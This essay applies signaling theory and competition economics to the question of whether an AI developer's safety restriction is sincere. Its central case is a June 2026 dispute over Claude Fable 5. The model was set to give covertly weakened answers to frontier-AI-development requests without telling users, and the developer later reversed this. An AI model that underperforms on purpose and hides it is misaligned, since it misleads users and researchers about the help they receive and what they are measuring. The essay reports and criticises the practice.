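# How outsiders can tell whether an AI developer's safety restriction is really about safety

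## A restriction with two possible motives

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and lets other people use them. A *developer restriction* is a limit it places on who may use its model or for what, or a limit it asks the law to place on everyone. Companies usually cite safety, arguing that a model that can break into computer networks or help design a pathogen should not be available to everyone. But some restrictions also hold back the company's competitors, and a company that wanted only that would cite safety too. Outsiders therefore have to judge a motive they cannot see. Signaling theory, a branch of economics about how actions can convey information that words alone cannot make credible, helps identify which actions would make the motive easier to judge.

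A dispute in June 2026 over a model from the American developer Anthropic shows the difficulty in an unusually clear form.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, in two configurations. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software, and made Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, the safeguards rely on classifiers, separate programs that screen requests for dangerous topics. When a classifier flagged a question about cyberattacks or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

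On page 13 of the 319-page document, Anthropic described a different kind of safeguard, for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (which run the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and chip design. The card no longer includes this wording, but the programmer Simon Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quotes it at length. Fable would still answer these requests itself rather than hand them to another model, but it would answer less well, without notifying the user. Anthropic named three methods: rewriting the request before the model reads it, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, and fine-tuning, which retrains a small part of the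 model. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explained that a user could ask for help, get a deliberately weakened answer and never learn of it. Critics began protesting within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the measure "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the episode strengthened the case that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball's complaint matters beyond this product because a restriction that looks self-serving also makes other safety claims less credible, including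 those of other companies. The timing made the restriction look worse, since Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports the more practical worry that academic researchers who test models or do AI research in the public interest could no longer be sure what they were measuring.

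Lambert made the case about motive most fully in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The essay grants that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology, and that it was consistently open about doing so. Lambert was suspicious because Anthropic had not built an ordinary visible classifier for frontier AI development, as Lambert would have expected if the company's leaders really considered it as dangerous as the other two. Lambert concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

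Late on 10 June Anthropic backed down and apologized, telling reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software that used Fable through Anthropic's API would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement to developers in which Anthropic explained its original choice. According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard by seeing when it triggers and rewording the request, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly.

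That explanation is plausible as engineering, and it partly answers Lambert. But it also means that Anthropic preferred an earlier release with a hidden safeguard to a later one with a visible safeguard, so its concern about AI development, however real, did not outweigh its wish to ship. Many sincere people make such trade-offs, but a company that cared only about its rivals would have had the same engineering problem and might have solved it the same way.

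### The restriction after June

Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restriction, though Willison had hoped it would drop the whole category. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safeguard now covers Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The listed tasks are distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and writing kernels (low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips". A newer model, Opus 5, answers the flagged requests.

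Among the smaller Opus models, Opus 5.5 has a similar restriction and passes flagged requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 5 has no such restriction, so customers can use an older model for work that is restricted on the newest one. A company worried about danger would restrict its newest models because the strongest models can speed up research the most. A company worried about its lead would do the same, because it needs to deny rivals only the model that would help them catch up.

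Exemptions are also uneven. Anthropic runs verification programs through which security professionals and life-science organizations can apply for looser safeguards, but its help pages mention no such program for AI developers. Anthropic's stated fear is about developers who may lack safeguards as good as its own, so a rival with equally good safeguards would seem to deserve an exemption. A company that wanted to keep rivals out would never want to offer one. Yet a sincere company might also hesitate, because it has no easy way to inspect a rival's safeguards and may fear a faster race no matter who takes part. The missing program is therefore weak evidence of a motive to exclude rivals, and a program that let careful rivals in would have been much stronger evidence of a safety motive.

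### Three reasons that fit both motives

Anthropic gave three reasons for the restriction: models' ability to speed up their own development, the existing ban on building competing models in its terms of service, and national security.

A model that helps engineers build its successor makes that successor arrive sooner, and the successor may help even more. In the original passage, Anthropic cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" and referred to a February 2026 risk report in which it had worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" without matching safeguards. On 4 June, five days before the release, it had published an essay on the same theme. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety, Anthropic wrote that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier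 development in a coordinated way.

These dates count against the idea that Anthropic invented the concern to justify a product decision in June, but they don't show that the concern drove the decision. A safety-minded company would want to slow "other AI developers" if it thought they were careless, but any leading company would also want to slow them if it thought they threatened its sales. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic left itself free to use the model for its own frontier research.

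The size of the danger is also uncertain, by Anthropic's own account. In the same document, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. A critic can ask why customers should lose a capability that has had so little effect on the company that uses it most. Anthropic can fairly reply that it was testing for dramatic acceleration, and that a smaller speedup across many competing developers could still do harm. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the company gave to that possibility.

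Anthropic also wrote that using Claude to develop competing models "already violates our Terms of Service". On its own, this is barely a reason, because a company writes its own terms and its motive for writing them is open to question. Anthropic added that technical enforcement avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It may think that a developer who breaks a contract will also be careless about safety. It may equally want a stronger way to exclude rivals than a contract, which stops only those who respect it.

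Anthropic's wording has added to the suspicion. A section heading in the revised system card still refers to "competitive use safeguards". *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's technical guide for programmers, has a refusal category for requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models" and cites the commercial terms as the reason. For biology and cybersecurity, the same table refers to harm. The wording is awkward for a safety measure, but it is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because the labels describe whom the restriction affects. At the frontier, the companies that might build a dangerous system are largely the ones that compete with Anthropic, so a label for one group also describes the other.

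**National security.** After the protests, Anthropic gave Fortune a further reason. A spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep adversaries from using Claude to close the gap, for example by optimizing their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This reason matches the current rule on kernels for non-standard chips well, but it explains the least of the restriction of any reason given. It does not explain why a university laboratory in Ohio should get a weaker answer about training infrastructure. It is also consistent with a competitive motive, since developers in rival countries are Anthropic's competitors too. Understanding AI interpreted the original measure as a defense against rivals, "especially in China".

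Stopping a customer from building a frontier model has one main effect, which is to slow a competitor. Both the safety benefit and the commercial benefit come from that effect, so the two motives are hard to distinguish, and studying the effect in more detail will not reveal which benefit the company wanted. A ban on writing malware, by comparison, prevents harm and barely affects rival laboratories, so it gives no reason to suspect a hidden commercial purpose.

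Anthropic may have had both motives. A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but says Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if those reasons were partly competitive. That is a sensible view of what a company may do with its own product, but it leaves open how far anyone should trust the company's account of its motives.

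### The same clause across the industry

Anthropic told Fortune that a ban on using a model to create competing AI systems is standard in the industry. The company had an interest in saying so, but other developers' terms support the claim. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. In the same period, Google's terms for the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use its Gemini models, barred the development of competing models. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, but its 2023 license for Llama 2 was stricter than both, barring the use of the model or its output to improve any other large language model. In 2024, with Llama 3.1, Meta dropped that ban and asked instead that any published model built using Llama or its output have a name that starts with "Llama".

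OpenAI's clause covered its models' output, Google's covered the service, and Meta's applied even to a model that competed with nobody. None of them depended on whether the model being built was dangerous. OpenAI's clause barred a small company from training a harmless rival chatbot on its output, but it did not cover a reckless project that did not compete. These are ordinary commercial protections that a company with no interest in safety would also write, and Meta's change of mind shows that a developer can loosen one for reasons of its own.

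In June 2026, Anthropic took a clause of this common type, began enforcing part of it with a classifier, and gave a safety reason. The change matters to customers because a contractual ban deters them only through fear of a lawsuit or a closed account, and they still have a fully capable model in the meantime. A classifier acts on the request itself and sometimes blocks innocent machine-learning work by mistake, as Anthropic acknowledges in its guide. Any developer with such a clause could do the same and give the same reason, so a judgment about Anthropic's character would not solve the problem of motive.

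### Sincere and excluding developers

Outsiders, including customers, rivals, regulators and the public, need to know which motive is behind a restriction. They can read the developer's terms and safety documents and see what the model refuses to do, but they cannot see the deliberations behind these things. Each of them has something to lose by guessing wrong. A customer has to decide whether to build a business on a model that may stop helping. A rival may copy the restriction or complain about it to a competition authority. Regulators face the largest choice when a developer asks them to turn its restriction into law, a request that critics often call regulatory capture. Outsiders who mistake a sincere company for a cynical one may reject a useful protection, while those who make the opposite mistake give a company power over its market.

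A developer's motive is hard to define because a company consists of many people, some of whom may care about catastrophe and others about revenue, and most decisions please both groups. A more usable test is whether the developer would keep the restriction if it brought no competitive gain. This is a but-for test, which lawyers use to determine whether something would have happened without a particular factor. A *sincere developer* would keep the restriction, while an *excluding developer* would drop it because its only reason for the restriction is the advantage of holding rivals back.

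In a case like Fable's, where the safety benefit comes from slowing other developers, "no competitive gain" in the test has to mean that rivals are slowed as before but the developer gets no advantage from it, such as extra customers, a longer lead or higher prices. If it meant that rivals were no longer slowed, the safety benefit would disappear too.

A little algebra makes the definition exact. Let *S* be the value that the developer itself places on the safety benefit of a restriction, *C* its competitive gain, and *K* what the restriction costs it in lost sales, engineering work and annoyed customers. The developer keeps the restriction when

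*S* + *C* > *K*.

A restriction is sincere when *S* > *K*, so that safety alone is worth the cost. It is excluding when *S* is no greater than *K* and the restriction is worthwhile only once *C* is added. If the cost is 3 and the competitive gain is 4, a developer that values the safety benefit at 5 is sincere even though it also profits, while one that values it at 1 is excluding even though it cares a little about safety. The test therefore works even when motives are mixed. It also allows developers to profit, because a test that only a company without commercial interests could pass would be useless in this industry.

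The test applies to a particular restriction as written, so the same company can be sincere about a narrow limit and use a broad one to exclude competitors. The test also distinguishes competitive gain from all other motives, not just from safety. A developer that would keep its restriction purely to protect its country's lead in chips passes, whatever one thinks of that aim, because the aim does not depend on the developer's own market position.

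Outsiders who see a restriction in force learn that *S* + *C* is greater than *K*. They can estimate *C* roughly from the state of the market, and *K* partly from the number of customers affected, but they can't observe *S*. In the Fable case *K* looks small, at least in sales, because Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Either a modest concern for safety or a modest wish to stay ahead would be enough to outweigh it. *K* turned out to be much larger for the hidden version, which caused anger and lost trust, and Anthropic abandoned it in less than two days. *K* is small for the visible version, so a developer with either motive could keep it.

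## What makes a signal informative

The simplest way for a developer to reveal its motive would be to state it. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk* because a false one is as easy to make as a true one, and usually neither requires any sacrifice.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk can be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows something a receiver does not. The sender makes a report, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different actions, exact reporting breaks down, because the sender would slant the reports and the receiver would adjust for the slant. Instead, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth.

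In a small version of the model, a regulator has to choose how strictly to limit access to a new AI model. The danger is between 0 and 1. The developer knows the true value, while the regulator thinks every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness to match the danger, but the developer wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount *b*, because strict limits also hurt its competitors. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen strictness and the strictness it wants.

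Say the developer reports only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *a*. On hearing "low", the regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the low range, *a*/2. On hearing "high", the regulator sets it at (1 + *a*)/2. The developer reports honestly only if it likes the two results equally well when the danger is exactly at the dividing line. Its preferred strictness there, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

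*a* + *b* = (1 + 2*a*)/4, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the regulator learns only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If *b* is 0.25 or more, no "low" range is possible, and the regulator learns nothing. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

A regulator can learn something from a developer's unsupported claims about how dangerous a model is if the two want roughly the same thing. Motive is harder to learn this way, because a sincere developer and one using the restriction to exclude others both want outsiders to believe it is about safety. Both have reason to say "this is for safety," so the statement doesn't help listeners distinguish between them.

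### Spence's model of education

Employers have the same problem with job applicants, who all say that they are good workers. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer could still tell them apart. In his model, employers cannot observe an applicant's ability before hiring, but they can observe education, which applicants choose and spend money, time and effort on.

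Workers in Group I produce 1 unit of value for the employer, and workers in Group II produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* but costs a Group II worker only *y*/2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer initially guesses that everyone with at least a threshold amount *t* of education is in Group II and everyone with less is in Group I. The employer therefore pays a wage of 2 to those who reach the threshold and 1 to those who don't.

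Workers respond to this pay scale. Nobody gains by stopping short of *t* or by going beyond it, so everyone gets either no education or exactly *t*. The employer's guess turns out to be right if two incentive conditions hold. Group I workers must do better without education:

1 > 2 − *t*.

Group II workers must do better with it:

2 − *t*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when *t* is between 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1.5, studying leaves a Group I worker with 0.5 and a Group II worker with 1.25, while not studying leaves either with 1. Only Group II workers study, so the employer can tell the groups apart. This *separating outcome* sustains itself because the workers turn out to be as productive as the employer expected.

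Separating the two groups of workers can leave both worse off than if education had never become a signal. If half the workers belong to each group and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the education threshold at 1.5, Group I workers get 1 and Group II workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education. A sincere developer is in a similar position when it takes on a burdensome commitment in order to distinguish itself from companies that would imitate it.

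Spence wrote about job applicants, who look for work too rarely to build a reputation as reliable signalers. AI developers are few, prominent and constantly making statements, so being caught in a lie could do them considerable harm later. This gives them more reason than an applicant to tell the truth, but only if someone can catch the lie. A leak or an audit could expose a false figure for the share of traffic that a safeguard affects, but a false account of motive is much harder to expose without a very candid internal email.

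### Why a large cost can prove nothing

In Spence's model, the employer can learn from education only because its cost differs between the two groups. If education cost both groups *y*, then whatever threshold the employer chose, either both groups would find it worth reaching or neither would. The employer would learn nothing, however large *y* was, so a large sacrifice doesn't by itself prove sincerity.

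Burning money to prove a commitment to safety doesn't help outsiders tell a sincere developer from one using safety as a pretext to exclude others. Suppose being believed is worth 9 units to each. Both will burn the money if 8 units is enough to convince outsiders, and neither will if it takes 10, so no amount distinguishes them. A large donation to AI safety research is somewhat more informative, because a sincere developer values some of what the money buys and so gives up less on balance.

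A bigger sacrifice is not always stronger evidence. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only uses up more of Group II's resources.

A signal does not always separate two groups, even when one group finds it harder to send. Spence considers a case in which education is available only in amounts of 1 or 3 units. Group I would be willing to get 1 unit to pass as Group II, and even Group II would not find 3 units worthwhile, so neither amount separates the groups. A sincere developer can face the same problem. It might be willing to give up a month's head start to prove its motive, while outsiders only know how to check whether it has published a policy or halted a product line. Neither commitment would help it prove its motive, because any developer would publish a policy and none would halt a product line.

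Spence also found *pooling outcomes*, in which both groups do the same thing and the employer learns nothing. In the same half-and-half population, if the employer treats everyone without education as average and the threshold for a wage of 2 is above 1, nobody studies, because the extra half unit of pay is less than what studying would cost either group. The employer then never tests its belief about what education would have shown. Likewise, if no developer ever offers a particular commitment, outsiders can't learn from experience what an offer would mean.

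Both groups may also send the signal. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone without 0.4 units of education belongs to Group I and pays such applicants 1, while treating everyone else as average and paying 1.5. After the cost of studying, Group I workers are left with 1.1 and Group II workers with 1.3. Both amounts are more than the 1 they would get without studying, so everyone studies. Spence calls such requirements prerequisites that "convey no information by virtue of their existence". Similarly, if every AI developer publishes a long safety document because its absence would look bad, outsiders learn nothing from the document's existence, though they may still learn a lot from its contents.

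A signal can also become less informative over time if the effort it takes becomes similar for everyone. *Making Talk Cheap*, by Galdin and Silbert (2025), studies this in job applications, which large language models can now write. As *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains, written applications used to be credible signals because the knowledge and effort they required were harder for some candidates to supply than for others. Galdin and Silbert simulated a labor market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from an estimated model, not a count of actual hires, but they give an idea of how useful a signal can be to the people who rely on it. Language models have presumably also made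 it easier to write a careful-looking safety policy, even for a company that doesn't intend to follow it.

### A worked example for AI developers

One complaint about the Fable restriction was that Anthropic could still use the model for its own frontier research. If outsiders ask a developer not to use its model for any research that it bars to others, and the developer agrees, they will believe that the restriction is about safety.

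Being believed is worth 9 to either kind of developer. It may bring fewer complaints to regulators, more trust from customers, or a better chance of the restriction becoming law. A developer that gives up its own use of the model loses research worth 12. The sincere developer thinks this research carries some risk and values avoiding that risk at 7, so its net loss is 12 − 7 = 5. For simplicity, we assume the excluding developer places no value on avoiding the risk, so it loses the full 12.

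Accepting would leave the sincere developer 4 better off (9 − 5) and the excluding developer 3 worse off (9 − 12). Only the sincere developer accepts, so outsiders can tell the two apart.

In general, let *B* be the worth of being believed, *G* the gain that the developer forgoes, and *R* the value that the sincere developer places on the risk avoided. The commitment separates the two when

*G* − *R* < *B* < *G*.

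With these numbers, *B* has to be between 5 and 12, a range whose width equals *R*. A developer that sincerely worries about its rivals but thinks its own research is nearly harmless might put *R* at 1, which narrows the range to between 11 and 12. It would then refuse the commitment at *B* = 9, just as an excluding developer would. So accepting the commitment is better evidence of sincerity than refusing it is of insincerity.

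Small changes in the circumstances can ruin the test.

| Circumstances | Worth of being believed | Gain forgone | Sincere developer's balance | Excluding developer's balance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 12 | +4 | −3 | Separating: only the sincere developer accepts |
| Belief is worth more | 15 | 12 | +10 | +3 | Pooling: both accept |
| The developer has a better unreleased model | 9 | 8 | +8 | +1 | Pooling: both accept |
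| Belief is worth little | 4 | 12 | −1 | −8 | Pooling: both refuse |

Being believed might be worth 15 if a legislature were about to turn the restriction into a law that bound every competitor. The excluding developer would then give up research worth 12 to look sincere. Outsiders could tell the two developers apart again by asking for a commitment that gives up 16. The excluding developer would refuse, while the sincere one would still accept because its net loss would be 9. What a developer gives up has to exceed what an excluding developer would gain from being believed, and that gain is probably largest when a government is paying attention.

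The case of an unreleased model is harder to judge, because outsiders may not know the model exists. A developer that has a stronger model in-house loses less by giving up the public one. Its forgone gain drops from 12 to 8, and the excluding developer comes out 1 ahead by accepting the commitment. The table keeps *R* at 7 for the sincere developer, which may be too high, because moving the same research to a stronger model may avoid no risk at all. But even with *R* at zero, the sincere developer would give up only 8 and would accept too. Outsiders who still believed that the commitment meant giving up 12 would take both developers for sincere.

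Belief may also be worth more to one developer than to the other. If the excluding developer has a bigger market to protect and values belief at 13 while the sincere one values it at 9, both accept a commitment that forgoes 12. It is also unrealistic to assume that an excluding developer cares nothing about risk. With *B* at 9 and *G* at 12, any developer that values the risk avoided, *R*, at more than 3 will accept. Outsiders therefore learn from acceptance only that *R* is above 3, which is good evidence of concern about safety but does not prove that the developer would pass the but-for test for every restriction it has.

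A similar calculation applies to a developer that submits to outside review or accepts an expiry date, though what each kind of developer stands to lose is different in those cases.

### When outsiders are unsure of the numbers

Outsiders will seldom know *B*, *G* or *R* precisely, and developers of the same kind will differ from one another. Spence similarly notes that employers can no longer sort applicants perfectly when signaling costs vary randomly. A commitment can still be informative if sincere developers are more likely to accept it than excluding developers are.

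Suppose outsiders at first think the two motives equally likely, and estimate that 80% of sincere developers and 20% of excluding developers would accept a certain commitment. If a developer accepts, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the estimates were 90% and 60%, it would rise only to 60%, and if both were 90%, it would stay at 50%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Outsiders can use it to judge where a real case falls between perfect separation and perfect pooling.

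The comparison with hiring is weaker when it comes to estimating these percentages. Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects mistaken beliefs about education before the next round of hiring. Outsiders rarely find out whether an AI developer was sincere, so they cannot count how many excluding developers accepted a similar commitment last year. They have to reason about who would lose what, and a mistake may last a long time because no later evidence arrives to correct it.

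### Four ways to pay for a signal

In the cases described so far, the developer gives something up immediately. Political scientists who study how governments make believable threats have distinguished other arrangements, which differ in when the sender loses something and whether later conduct affects how much it loses.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways leaders can send a costly signal. A leader who *sinks costs* spends money up front, for example by mobilizing troops. A leader who *ties hands* makes a public threat or promise that will anger voters if the leader fails to carry it out. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying hands, although the ability to do so makes war more likely. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real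 case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted the costs of signals by when the sender pays them and whether they depend on its later conduct. This gives four types, of which Fearon had named two. *Installment costs* fall due in the future whatever the sender does. Quek's example is the upkeep of an American nuclear base in a country that the United States has promised to defend. The sender pays *reducible costs* now but can offset them later by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money at once, and recovers some of it through lower losses if it goes to war as it threatened.

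The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in 2023. The examples in the table come from CSET.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
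| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender offsets the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one that costs the sender something if they back down or fail to make good on it. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs poorly, since the sender has incurred those either way. It also omits the most important comparison in Spence's model, between what the signal costs a sender who means it and what it costs one who doesn't. A testing facility costs both kinds of developer the same to build, so it is informative about motive only to the extent that the sincere developer wants it for its own sake. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* sensibly cautions that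 companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

Tying hands can help outsiders identify sincere promises because only a developer that intends to break its promise expects to incur the penalty. But this holds only if outsiders can detect a breach and the penalty is larger than the profit from cheating. A promise about what a company does with its models internally may meet neither condition.

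Real signals usually mix the mechanisms. Quek notes that building a foreign base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost, and that the two affect observers differently. A sender who can stop paying installments sends a weaker signal than one who cannot, and may also need to tie its hands, for instance with a contract that penalizes it for stopping. An AI developer that funds an outside testing group year by year is in this position, but one that hands over ten years' funding at the start is not. Quek also ran experiments on how people judge the four kinds of signal, not on whether the signals deserve belief.

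### When the pretender gains more

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the newest application of these ideas to AI, is less encouraging about some of them. It considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about states, and about an advantage so large that it might end ordinary competition between them, but the problem has a similar structure to that of a developer with a hidden motive.

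They argue that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to the task. An aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one, because if others leave it alone until it has overwhelming power, it can then dominate them. It will therefore accept any fixed cost that a restrained state would accept. This is an extreme version of the example above, in which belief is worth 13 to the pretender and 9 to the sincere party. How far the argument applies to AI companies depends on what an excluding developer could do with the trust it wins. The pretender's gain is modest if trust brings a few more customers, but could be very large if trust brings a law that keeps rivals permanently behind.

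Patell and Guest raise a related objection to tying hands. The penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed what even an aggressive state would gain by breaking it, and they doubt that damage to a country's reputation is enough. Voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign rivals if the country benefits, and shareholders might be just as forgiving of a company.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. A state could place assets in escrow with a third party and recover them only if it kept its commitment. This doesn't rely on anyone's indignation. But the deposit has to be worth more than the gain from cheating, and there is little precedent for such arrangements between states. A deposit large enough to deter a company seems easier to imagine, although someone would still have to decide whether the company had broken its word.

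They also raise two problems that the simple models leave out. In the *power shift* problem, a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a party that AI has made far richer or stronger. In the *type shift* problem, the sender may change. Spence's workers keep the same ability, but governments and companies change leaders, and leaders change their minds. An AI developer might make a sincere commitment under one chief executive and become an excluding developer under the next, or after selling shares to less patient investors. A signal sent before the change is evidence about the company as it was then. If a restriction may last for years, outsiders therefore have reason to prefer commitments that later management would find expensive to abandon.

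### Beneficence signaling

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) defines signals more broadly. Beneficence signaling is any way AI developers can express that their technology and development process are good for society, including ethics principles, agreements to undergo audits, and scores on fairness tests. It also includes things a company does without meaning to communicate anything, because outsiders can draw conclusions from whatever they observe.

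This helps with a case like Fable's, in which some of the evidence was unintended. Presumably nobody at Anthropic chose the heading "competitive use safeguards" to inform the public about motive, but critics could still use it as a clue. Such clues are useful because the company had less reason to stage them. But they are also ambiguous, and a careful company can learn to avoid leaving them.

Rosenstock writes that two companies may publish the same ethical commitments, one honestly and the other to please customers and regulators, and that there is no way to detect the difference in intention directly. Even if the people who wrote the principles were honest, the company's incentives may lead it to act differently. Companies can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by advertising a good score on one measure and leaving out a poor score on a related one.

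Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, and treats cost and difficulty of faking as two views of the same thing. The paper's examples come from biology. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle could hardly imitate the leap. Poisonous frogs warn off predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can have bright colors too, and the more of these there are, the less a predator should infer from the color. Most of what AI developers publish about their own good intentions is closer to the frogs' colors, because developers without those intentions could publish the same things.

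Signals also stop being informative when people reward them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In colonial India, a reward for dead cobras, intended to reduce their number, is said to have led people to breed them. In the worked example, each new reward for a commitment raises *B*, and when *B* passes *G* the excluding developers begin to accept. A regulator that finds an informative commitment and then offers generous privileges to every company that makes it may therefore make the commitment uninformative. Rosenstock recommends using a variety of signals because a company will find it harder to stage many at once than to perfect one.

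Another of Rosenstock's suggestions comes from university teaching. Now that students can have ChatGPT write their essays, teachers can set work that students cannot do well without learning something. This is more practical than policing students, which is a poor long-term answer, or making them all love learning, which most teachers cannot do. Outsiders can likewise choose commitments that are useful even if the AI developer is insincere. If an excluding developer gives up its own risky research for three years merely to look sincere, outsiders have misjudged its motive, but the research has still not taken place.

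## How a safety restriction can pay the company that makes it

A restriction that costs a company money can still make it richer if it costs competitors more. This gain is the competitive gain *C* in the condition *S* + *C* > *K*. If *C* is large enough, a developer has reason to adopt a safety restriction, obey it strictly and ask for a law that extends it to everyone, even if the developer doesn't care about safety.

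### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive or difficult instead of improving its own. Salop and Scheffman (1983) described this strategy, called *raising rivals' costs*, in their paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A competitor with higher costs sells less, so the company can immediately raise its price or market share. This is often cheaper than predatory pricing, the best-known way to drive out a competitor, in which a company sells at a loss until its rival closes and then charges more. A company that raises its rivals' costs gains even if they survive, and it doesn't need enough money to outlast them. Salop and Scheffman include government regulation among the possible methods, and they note that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the company that wanted it.

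A company can even raise rivals' costs by paying its own workers more. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals’ fixed costs*, trace the idea to the economist Oliver Williamson, who analyzed an industry-wide wage agreement in 1968. The dominant companies paid the higher wages too, but the agreement hurt their smaller competitors more because the smaller companies relied more on labor.

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In a simple example, a leader and a rival sell the same service, which at first costs them nothing to produce. The price is 30 minus the total number of units sold, and each company chooses how much to sell given the other's sales. Then a safety rule adds 2 to the leader's cost per unit and 5 to the rival's.

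| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 12.3 |
| Leader's sales | 10 | 10.3 |
| Leader's profit | 100 | 106.8 |
| Rival's sales | 10 | 7.3 |
| Rival's profit | 100 | 53.8 |

The rival cuts its sales, which pushes the price up by 2.3. The leader's cost has risen by only 2, so it earns slightly more on each unit and sells slightly more units. This fits Salop and Scheffman's general condition that the price the leader can charge for its original output must rise by more than its own average cost.

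A rule that is merely harder on the rival may not be enough. If the leader's extra cost is *L* and the rival's is *R*, the leader's profit in this market is

(30 − 2*L* + *R*)²/9,

which is above the original 100 only when *R* is more than twice *L*. Had the rule cost the rival 3 instead of 5, the leader's profit would have fallen to 93.4. So a critic who wants to show that a company gains from a safety rule has to show more than that the company finds compliance easier than others do.

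Much of the cost of AI safety rules is probably fixed. A risk assessment takes about as much work for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a million. Fixed costs don't raise prices in the way the example describes, but they can make a small company close or keep a new one from starting. Salop and Scheffman count this as another way for the leader to gain.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

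A company that wants a rule for commercial reasons seldom has to argue for it alone. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) illustrates this with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day.

Yandle, an economist, had joined the federal government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators how to avoid needlessly expensive rules. Many of them already knew the economics. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that Yandle's office would get rid of them. Yandle concluded that businesses often want regulators to protect them from competition, and that a well-designed rule can do this while people believe it serves only the public interest.

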